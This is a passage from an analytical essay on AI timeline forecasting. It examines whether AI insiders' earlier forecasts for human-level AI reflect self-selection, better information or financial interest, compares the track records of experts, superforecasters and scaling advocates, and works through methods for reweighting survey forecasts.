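| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers expected HLMI more than twenty years sooner than the experts did. If optimists go into AI, then either expertise made them much more cautious or the readers were unusually optimistic. The readers found the survey through an article about a program that had beaten top poker players, so they were probably not typical of the public. In other comparisons, such as the LEAP questions on software tasks, the public gives later dates than experts. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics had similar views.

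The selection argument is therefore better supported for AGI research than for AI as a whole. AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers in the MIRI collection, in the 2018 survey and, less clearly, in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

The argument is also simplest if optimism shifts all of a person's forecasts, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Walsh found that respondents who gave earlier HLMI dates also thought more occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, though this may partly reflect the difference between readers and experts. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reported a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Researchers who expected milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller sooner did not expect HLMI any sooner. People may be optimistic about HLMI in particular, in which case their forecasts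 of nearer events would not show it.

### What insiders may know

Insiders may instead give earlier dates because they have better evidence. Researchers at the leading companies work with models before release and see unpublished experimental results. Sarma and colleagues write that the companies own the most informative data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Outsiders learn about this largely from the companies' own researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

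Direct experience can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced programmers worked with and without the AI tools of early 2025. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a reason not to assume that people who use AI every day can judge its effects accurately.

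Selection, information and motives such as money would all make insiders early, but they should leave different traces:

| Observation | Selection | Better information | Wishful thinking or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' views before they joined | Already early | Like other people's | Like other people's |
| Outsiders see the same evidence | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Short-term forecasts come due | Insiders expected too much | Insiders were more accurate | Insiders expected too much |
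| Insiders leave the field | They stay early | They stay early for a while | They move later |

The first row suggests a fairly simple study. A company could ask all job applicants for their timelines and ask them again two years later, whether or not it had hired them. The applicants would be similarly optimistic to begin with, but only those it hired would see the internal evidence. If the two groups still gave similar dates, access to that evidence would not explain why insiders expect AI sooner. If the people it hired moved to earlier dates and the others didn't, selection could not be the whole explanation, though being paid by the company might also have moved their dates. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

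Even if researchers at AI companies had short timelines before they joined, that would not prove that selection is the cause of their optimism. A student who read the first papers on how language models improve with size might have expected faster progress for good reasons, and applied to an AI company because of that expectation. The student's short timeline would then reflect information that was available to many people but that few took seriously.

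Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI, ChatGPT's release let everyone try a kind of system few had used before, and the survey's HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The wider field thus moved towards the dates that insiders had been giving, which fits the information explanation but would also fit an overreaction to one impressive product. Colleagues at the same organisation who see the same data still disagree widely, so shared evidence does not always close the gap.

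Surveying the same people repeatedly would help, because a change in who belongs to the group can't explain a change in their answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with 49 people who had answered the first ESPAI in 2016. By 2019 their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from the wider samples moved only from 2058 to 2060. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, but three more years of experience evidently did not make these researchers much more optimistic. A larger panel could show whether researchers in general approaches change their forecasts first and the rest of the field follows.

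The gap may well have more than one cause. Suppose half of an 18-year gap came from selection and half from better information that pointed to the right date. If a tenth of researchers were insiders, the insiders' dates would be about eight years too early and everyone else's about ten years too late. The two errors would partly cancel in an average, so ignoring either group would be a mistake.

### Wishful thinking and money

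*Optimal Expectations*, an economics paper, models wishful thinking as a trade-off. People are happier now if they overrate the chance that their investments will succeed, but the same optimism leads them to make worse decisions. A researcher who has spent ten years on an approach has made this kind of investment. Optimism might lead her to choose worse experiments, but it does her no harm in an anonymous survey, so her answers there may be more wishful than the beliefs she acts on.

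If wishful thinking strongly affected forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, people who expect HLMI to be good for humanity should expect it sooner than people who fear it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 289 respondents and found almost no association. This result counts against only one kind of wishful thinking, because a researcher can want her own approach to succeed without having strong views about what HLMI would do to humanity.

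AI Impacts also lists self-serving bias and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. People in general approaches are working toward HLMI itself, so the planning fallacy, like Van den Steen's mechanism, should affect their HLMI dates more than those of specialists. None of the surveys separates this effect from selection.

Commercial interest is easier to look for, because surveyors can ask where people work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared founders, executives, engineers, researchers, academics and students. For systems that could do 90% or 99% of tasks, they found no significant differences between the roles. For systems that could do half of all tasks, researchers expected to wait about twice as long as founders did, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues estimated that academics expected to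 wait about 19% longer than other respondents did, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% shorter to 69% longer.

So there is no good evidence that working in industry makes ordinary researchers give earlier dates, but the surveys are too small to rule out a substantial effect. They also provide little evidence about the heads of today's leading companies, who make forecasts in public while raising far more money than a typical founder did in 2018. Money could affect those public statements without affecting anonymous answers. Comparing public and anonymous forecasts from the same people would test this.

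The companies' spending is some evidence that their leaders mean what they say. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as one of the more robust signals about timelines because investors lose money if they are wrong, but the paper also warns that markets can be irrational. An executive who talked about AGI only to attract investors would have little reason to spend the money as if AGI were close. But spending can't rule out self-selection, since a sincere optimist would spend the same way.

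### Pessimists choose their fields too

If self-selection is a reason to discount the forecasts of AGI researchers, who chose an approach they believed in, it is also a reason to discount the forecasts of people who chose something else. In the invented example, the nine-tenths who stayed out forecast a date that was, as a group, four years too late only because the optimists had left them. Some groups' forecasts may be too late by much more.

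Researchers whose own area is progressing slowly might expect HLMI later than others do. Roboticists might expect it much later, because robots still struggle with tasks that children find easy. In Walsh's survey, however, their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was only four years later than the AI experts', and their date for a 10% chance was two years earlier. They also thought slightly fewer of 70 listed occupations were at risk within two decades, 29.0 on average against 31.1, but Walsh found no significant difference between the two groups. This is only one comparison, from 2017, but it gives little support to the idea that roboticists make the average forecast later.

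Supporters of a rival approach have a reason to underrate the leading one. In the example with two approaches, each camp's forecast for the approach it had rejected was 5.6 years too late. But both camps would still give an early date for HLMI if they thought their own approach could produce it. People who do specialised work and expect no general approach to succeed are more likely to give dates that are too late. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would produce AGI, but the results don't show whether this was because of what they knew or because they had chosen other work. No survey since Müller and Bostrom's seems to have compared the HLMI dates of people who favour different approaches.

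Long-serving researchers may give late dates because they learned from seeing earlier waves of enthusiasm fail, or because they formed their expectations when methods were much weaker and have not revised them enough. Walsh cites a 2016 survey in which Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of AAAI, mostly eminent researchers, when AI would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Those are late dates, but superintelligence is a more demanding standard than HLMI, and Etzioni had no group of younger researchers for comparison.

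Surveys that include both generations find no clear difference. Long-serving respondents to the first ESPAI reported much slower progress in their own areas, but experience had no significant effect on the date they forecast for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues also detected no effect of years since a first degree, and their estimate pointed slightly towards earlier dates for older researchers.

People who leave a field are the hardest to assess, because surveys of recent authors rarely reach them. Suppose that in the first invented example the less optimistic half of the joiners later give up. The forecasts of those who stay are then 41 years early on average, up from 35 before anyone left. The forecasts of those who gave up are still 29 years early, so they would seem optimistic to the public but pessimistic to their former colleagues. Some real researchers may have left because they saw from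 the inside that an approach was failing, and a survey of current researchers would miss what they learned. Others may have left for better pay or a different city. No timeline survey seems to have followed such people, so there is no evidence on whether their forecasts are later or more accurate than those of colleagues who stayed.

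## Which groups have forecast AI progress better

Past forecasts can help show whether insiders are well informed or merely optimistic. Well-informed insiders should have predicted nearer events more accurately than other people, while merely optimistic ones should have predicted more progress than occurred. Several organisations have scored AI forecasts, but mostly for broad groups such as "experts" and "superforecasters".

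### Simon, Minsky and Legg

The leading general approach of the 1960s was symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 without such machines existing. Both men knew more about AI than almost anyone else at the time, but giving them extra weight would have made a forecast from the 1960s worse.

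The AGI researchers of 2009 are harder to judge, because those polled by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel gave even odds of Nobel-level AI by 2045, which is still 19 years away. Some shorter forecasts from that period have failed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites a 2011 prediction that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which had not happened by 2021.

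Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, based his early forecasts largely on the growth of computing power. In 2011 he thought human-level AI would most likely arrive around 2025, and his mean estimate was 2028. His forecast is unresolved, though the average forecast in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has moved towards it since 2016.

People remember Legg's forecast partly because large neural networks went on to dominate the field. In 2011 nobody knew they would, so anyone looking for a committed minority to trust could also have picked researchers in whole brain emulation, cognitive architectures or logic-based systems. Suppose ten such groups had each predicted human-level AI within twenty years and one turned out to be right. That group's record would look perfect in hindsight, but a policy of trusting such groups would have worked one time in ten.

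Forecasters also get more attention when they turn out to be right. Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, and OpenAI hired him a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader in 2025 could have mistaken the scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. This praise comes from Scott Alexander, who helped with Kokotajlo's next scenario. Even if it is fair, few people review the 2021 scenarios that turned out wrong.

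### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to avoid this problem by using every prediction they could get. They collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They compared the 62 dated predictions labelled "expert" with the 33 labelled "non-expert" and found nearly the same pattern in both. In 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones, the date was 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had typically been made about as far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to timeline forecasts.

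Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

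AI Impacts used an edited version of the same collection for the comparison described earlier, in which AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. That difference doesn't show which group is more accurate.

The 15 failures cannot show it either. Human-level AI has not arrived, so a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, which means every failure came from someone who expected AI too soon. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take more than forty years was right, but would not appear in a list of failures. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s suggests that most of them did expect it to take that long, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. Predictions that are too late cannot be counted as failures until human-level AI arrives.

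Armstrong and Sotala also make a theoretical argument that the spreadsheet error does not affect. Experts tend to judge well when a task is repetitive and they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasting human-level AI meets neither condition. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", progress that needs new ideas. People predict grind fairly well and insight badly. Advocates of scaling believe that HLMI now requires only grind. If they are correct, the people training the largest models probably do know more about when HLMI will arrive, since they see how much each increase in scale achieves, but they have no such advantage if HLMI needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala would therefore accept a forecast based on grind only from someone who had first made a good case that no new insight is needed.

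Armstrong's follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of the field set out their hopes, and Dreyfus's criticism of AI. He and his co-authors found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. The second finding is a reason to prefer an insider who publishes a calculation to one who only gives a date.

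### The milestones in the ESPAI

The ESPAI also asks about narrower achievements, and some of those forecasts have come due. In both 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers in June 2023, with judges ruling on doubtful cases. These are some of the median dates that respondents gave for a 50% chance:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached, according to Alexander |
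|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
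| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

Alexander thought the 2016 respondents had done remarkably well, with six milestones reached sooner than they forecast and six later. But his table seems to contain seven or eight late ones. He also counts two of the early milestones, transcribing accented speech and filming a scene from a new angle, as achieved when grading the 2016 forecasts but not the 2022 ones. Without those two, four were early and seven or eight were late, which would make the 2016 respondents slightly too optimistic.

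The 2022 respondents look much worse. AI had reached nine milestones by June 2023, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. In a well-calibrated set of 32 forecasts, about three events should arrive that early. However, ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the milestones, so the eight surprises were not independent. All nine milestones also came sooner than the median forecasts, but this is weaker evidence because the earliest median date was 2024, so any milestone reached by mid-2023 had to be early.

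Some of the rulings are debatable. The judges counted poker as achieved because the program Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019. But winning the World Series means outlasting a large field in a tournament, so respondents who gave 2027 may not have missed an existing achievement. Alexander says AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, while 80,000 Hours thinks it may have met that condition in 2023 and certainly had by 2024. The 2022 forecast was too late on either account, but by different amounts.

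Some of the largest errors in the 2016 forecasts may not have been visible in 2023. The 2016 forecast of 2051 for the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, was probably far too late, since AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The 2022 respondents had moved the Putnam date to 2027.

Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. They expected Angry Birds first. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if respondents had always named the same number of years from the present. That suggests many of them were giving a wait that sounded reasonable. An advocate of scaling might have expected essays, factual answers and programming to arrive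 together, as they nearly did with ChatGPT, but no one has published scores that separate scaling advocates from other respondents.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The best comparison of groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

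| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result in the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

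Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the AI experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the superforecasters' probability. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so if we treat them as a single surprise, the experts' probability was roughly three times the superforecasters'. For all four together, the ratio would be about 65 if the outcomes were independent.

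This is some of the best evidence that knowledge of AI helps in forecasting it. But in climate technology, the tournament's experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and there the experts did worse. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may generally expect fast progress in their own fields. If so, the AI experts did better partly because AI happened to progress quickly.

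Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, also beat the typical individual. Extending trends is close to how advocates of scaling argue, but many of the questions were about rare or slow-moving events, which favour such rules.

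Few of the experts were AI specialists. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, counts only five specialists who answered one question about AGI and nine who answered another. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the experts' figures noticeably. It is also unclear how many of these specialists, if any, trained large models.

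One set of tournament forecasts bears more directly on scaling because it covers growth in spending on the largest training runs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year and experts about 6% to 20%, while the research organisation Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in about seven years at 10% annual growth and in about 18 months at 60%. 80,000 Hours points out that the superforecasters' predictions about the computing power used in training have already proved wrong. A company researcher who knew the budget for the next training run could have corrected those predictions without being any better at judging how close HLMI was.

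### Early results from LEAP

The LEAP panel was also too cautious on the questions that have some results. One question used METR's time horizon, which measures how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

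On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks, more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December had happened. The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. The question asks for the best result of the year, so the final answer can't be lower than this. The model existed before METR published its score, so some Anthropic staff could probably have beaten the panel on this question. Such an advantage lasts for months, so it would help much less with a question about 2050.

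On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems, the median LEAP expert forecast a score of 14%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

Superforecasters, experts and members of the public also forecast when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI's forecasts of world events with those superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that the superforecasters' date may prove closest, although the question was when AI would beat superforecasters, not when it would match them.

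In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes even the claim of parity. It says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that this is a small sample. The company has an obvious interest in the answer. The superforecasters on the panel had a similar interest, yet they expected AI to overtake them sooner than the other groups expected.

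### People who expect scaling to succeed soon

Most forecasters in the tournament and on LEAP expected HLMI or AGI to be decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a group with much earlier dates. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and X followers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Almost three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They probably share many of the expectations of scaling researchers, though they are not a sample of that group.

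| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise as a share of forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
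| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |

The last column compares how far each measure rose with how far the median forecaster expected it to rise. Only one of these figures is well below 100%, whereas most should be if people with early HLMI dates were simply too optimistic about AI. The revenue figure exaggerates the forecasters' error, because the starting point was already out of date when they answered. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and by that estimate it still grew almost fivefold in a year. The forecasters did overestimate on a question about public opinion, where the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem and the outcome was about 0.6%.

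Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of these results, this comes closest to testing the second premise of the dilution claim, and it does not support giving extra weight to people with early dates. However, the comparison groups respondents by when they expect HLMI, and some who expect it by 2030 may never have trained a model.

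The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, made bolder forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the roughly 21 months from publication to automated programming become 32, and the roughly 33 months to superintelligence become 51, which moves the two events to late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this it puts the stage from automated programming to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

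The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The project sorted its 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gives 58% to 66%. A simple average of the predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thinks would otherwise count too much. For METR's time horizon, the result is 104% of the pace in one version of the project's model but 66% of the pace in its original published chart, which contained an error.

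The individual errors went both ways:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, while OpenAI reached it in October.
- AI had sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the project now thinks its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 was too high.

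The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, although the grades are not flattering. They had presented it as somewhat faster than their median forecasts, so the shortfall overstates how wrong those forecasts were. And predicting mid-2025 from April 2025 was not very hard. Still, this group, which has a general approach, expected too much progress over nine months, as we would expect if the selection argument is right.

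*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has been tested over a longer period. It predicted that continued scaling would lead to AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. "On track" is a generous standard, since a forecast can be on track until shortly before it fails.

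Musk, one of the company heads, suggested that AI might surpass any single human by the end of 2025, which was too early on any ordinary reading. 80,000 Hours still counts company heads among those who have been most right about recent progress, though it judges them too optimistic overall. Todd's scores over 18 months, described earlier, are broadly consistent with this assessment.

People who expected rapid progress seem to have made smaller errors recently than the wider field. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace means that events take about one and a half times as long as forecast. The ESPAI's 2022 respondents predicted that five milestones would take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them in about three months. These examples are not a fair sample, because Alexander could only grade milestones that AI had already reached, but the tournament and LEAP results support the same conclusion.

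### From benchmarks to human-level AI

AI has improved very quickly since 2022, so anyone who tended to predict fast progress would have scored well, even without special knowledge. The same tendency would have led to poor scores from 1965 to 1985. Distinguishing skill from luck requires forecasts by the same people over both fast and slow periods, or questions about which areas will progress faster than others. The ESPAI milestones could be used to make this second kind of comparison, because each respondent's forecasts put writing essays, folding laundry and playing poker in some order.

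The small number of questions is also a problem. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 190 independent yes-or-no questions to distinguish a forecaster who gets 60% of them right from one who guesses. The institute's comparison of experts and superforecasters used four AI outcomes, all closely related. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

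Even people with a long record of accurate benchmark forecasts might not forecast HLMI well. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI around 2031 and Erdil expects it to take several decades. An important part of their disagreement is about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. Two such people could forecast every benchmark equally well and still be decades apart on HLMI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so picking the best short-term forecasters would not have favoured either side of the debate about those risks.

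The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by 2030, which will be a more relevant test. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, while the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If he does say so, the experts will have been much less wrong, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have done only slightly better.

No organisation seems to have scored forecasts by the approach that the forecasters work on. The ESPAI may already have some of the data needed for this, because its questions have covered both milestones and the area in which respondents have worked longest. If the same people answered both sets of questions, someone could check whether researchers in language processing or deep learning forecast the milestones more accurately than researchers in robotics or planning.

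## Ways to reweight or correct the combined forecast

Because nobody seems to have scored forecasts by approach, an analyst who wants to weight researchers unequally has to get the weights from somewhere else. The hypothetical panel shows how much difference each way of doing this would make. Ten of its members work on a general approach and give a 60% chance of HLMI by a certain date, and the other ninety give 10%. If the ten hold a share w of the total weight, the combined forecast in percent is

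60w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 50w

If everyone is weighted equally, w is 0.1 and the forecast is 15%. Each additional 0.1 of w raises the forecast by five percentage points. When the ten get half the weight, the forecast is 35% and each of them counts as much as nine of the others.

An analyst who thinks the ten are biased can instead leave w alone and lower their 60%.

### Matching a defined population

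Pollsters correct an uneven sample by giving each person in a group the weight

(group's share of the population) / (group's share of the respondents)

If a fifth of all researchers worked on general approaches but only ten of the 100 panelists did, each of those ten would have a weight of 2 and each of the other ninety about 0.9. The forecast would rise to 20%. If only a twentieth of all researchers worked on general approaches, it would fall to 12.5%.

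Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey provides enough data to try this, treating everyone invited as the population. Each reply from an AGI participant would get a weight of 0.48, and each reply from the Greek AI association a weight of 2.98. The 26 Greek replies would then hold 46% of the total weight. Unequal weights also make an average less precise. The 170 weighted replies would be only as precise as about 97 equally weighted ones (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). The correction assumes that the 26 Greek members who replied think like the 224 who didn't.

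Giving each industry respondent a weight of about 1.5 would make up for the low response rate from industry in the 2023 ESPAI, but it would give the same increase to someone who trains frontier models and someone who predicts demand for a supermarket. To reweight by approach, an analyst would need to know how many researchers work on general approaches, and nobody appears to have counted them.

The combined forecast also depends on who is surveyed. AI Impacts points out that people sorting themselves into groups by optimism doesn't bias a forecast unless some groups make more predictions than others. Some groups did make more in the timeline surveys it knew of. About 80% of those surveys were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of that 80% at AGI researchers in particular. Removing the selection effect completely would mean also surveying everyone who might have gone into AI but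 didn't, and most of those people know little about it.

Even a perfectly representative sample would not settle the dilution claim. A census of AI researchers would have no sampling error, but it would still give the same weight to someone who knows a great deal about the date as to someone who knows nothing about it.

### Giving each approach equal weight

An analyst can also average the forecasts within each approach, and then average the approaches:

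(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G) / G

where m₁ to m_G are the mean forecasts of G groups. With two groups, the general approach and everyone else, the panel's forecast is (60 + 10) / 2 = 35%.

Adamczewski did something similar when he merged the ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL answers. Fewer people had answered the FAOL question, so he drew repeatedly from their answers until both questions had equal weight. The same method would work for approaches, but copying ten people's answers until there are ninety adds no information, so any margin of error should still reflect ten people.

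The result depends heavily on how the analyst divides the field:

| Groups | Forecast |
|---|---|
| General approach; everyone else | 35% |
| General approach; three broad areas | 22.5% |
| General approach; nine subfields | 15% |
| Language models; world models; everyone else | 43% |

The last row assumes that the ten split into two camps, each giving 60%. The forecast nearly triples between the third row and the fourth, even though nobody on the panel changes their estimate anywhere in the table. A subfield could also double its influence by splitting in two.

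Sarma and colleagues propose dividing people by outlook. Their "scaling maximalists" expect more computing power to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning needs further ideas, and "economic skeptics" doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly. If each camp got a third of the weight and the ten were the only scaling maximalists, the panel's forecast would be about 27%. But the economic skeptics disagree with the others about AGI's economic effects, which the HLMI question doesn't cover, and one person can be both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. Dividing people by outlook is also circular. If a camp is defined partly by its early date, giving it a third of the weight assumes that early dates deserve a third of the weight.

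Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers look at the model of progress behind each forecast instead of treating every forecast as an independent data point. They also suggest testing plans against each camp's scenario rather than averaging the camps. This lets planners avoid choosing weights, but anyone who needs a single probability still has to choose them.

### Allowing for shared evidence

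Researchers who read the same papers and work with the same models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that each person's forecast has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of r. The error of the group's average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, it would be σ²/n. The group therefore carries as much information as

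n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. Survey statisticians know the factor 1 + (n − 1)r as Kish's design effect. However many people a group has, its effective number can't exceed 1/r.

At r = 0.5, the ten count as 10 / 5.5 = 1.8 people and the ninety as 90 / 45.5 = 2.0. Weighting the groups by these numbers gives the ten 48% of the weight and a forecast of about 34%. The eighty extra people in the larger group add almost nothing, because at this r a group of any size counts as at most two people.

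| Correlation among the ten | Correlation among the ninety | The ten count as | The ninety count as | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 20% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because people who work on one approach probably share more evidence than ninety people spread over vision, robotics and planning do. If so, allowing for shared evidence raises the ten researchers' weight much less than it does in the version with equal correlations.

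The calculation also assumes that the two groups err independently. If the correlation between the errors of a member of the ten and a member of the ninety were 0.3, the best weights would still give about 33%. At 0.45 they would give 28%, and at 0.5 they would give 15% again, because all 100 people would then be equally correlated, leaving no reason to treat them as two groups. Some correlation between the groups is likely, since all AI researchers see the same public results. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the same benchmarks.

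The other assumption is that members of both groups are equally reliable. If the ten's errors were typically half as large as the ninety's, their variance would be a quarter as large, and each of the ten should get four times the weight. At r = 0.5, the forecast would then be 49%. If the ten's errors were instead twice as large as the ninety's, it would be 19%. The result therefore depends on an assumption about which group knows more.

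Estimating r would take many past forecasts by the same people on questions that now have answers. Agreement on one open question isn't enough, because ten people who all say 60% may have copied each other or may each have reached that figure from good evidence.

### Discounting insiders for optimism

Weights account for how noisy a group's forecasts are. If the ten researchers lean early because optimists joined the group, their forecasts all err in the same direction, and the analyst has to adjust the forecasts themselves.

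It is convenient to do this in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the corrected probability then always stays between 0% and 100%. The ten's 60% becomes 0.41 and the ninety's 10% becomes −2.20. If selection accounts for a share d of the gap, the ten's corrected log-odds are

0.41 − d × (0.41 + 2.20)

With d at one half, this is −0.90, or a probability of 29%.

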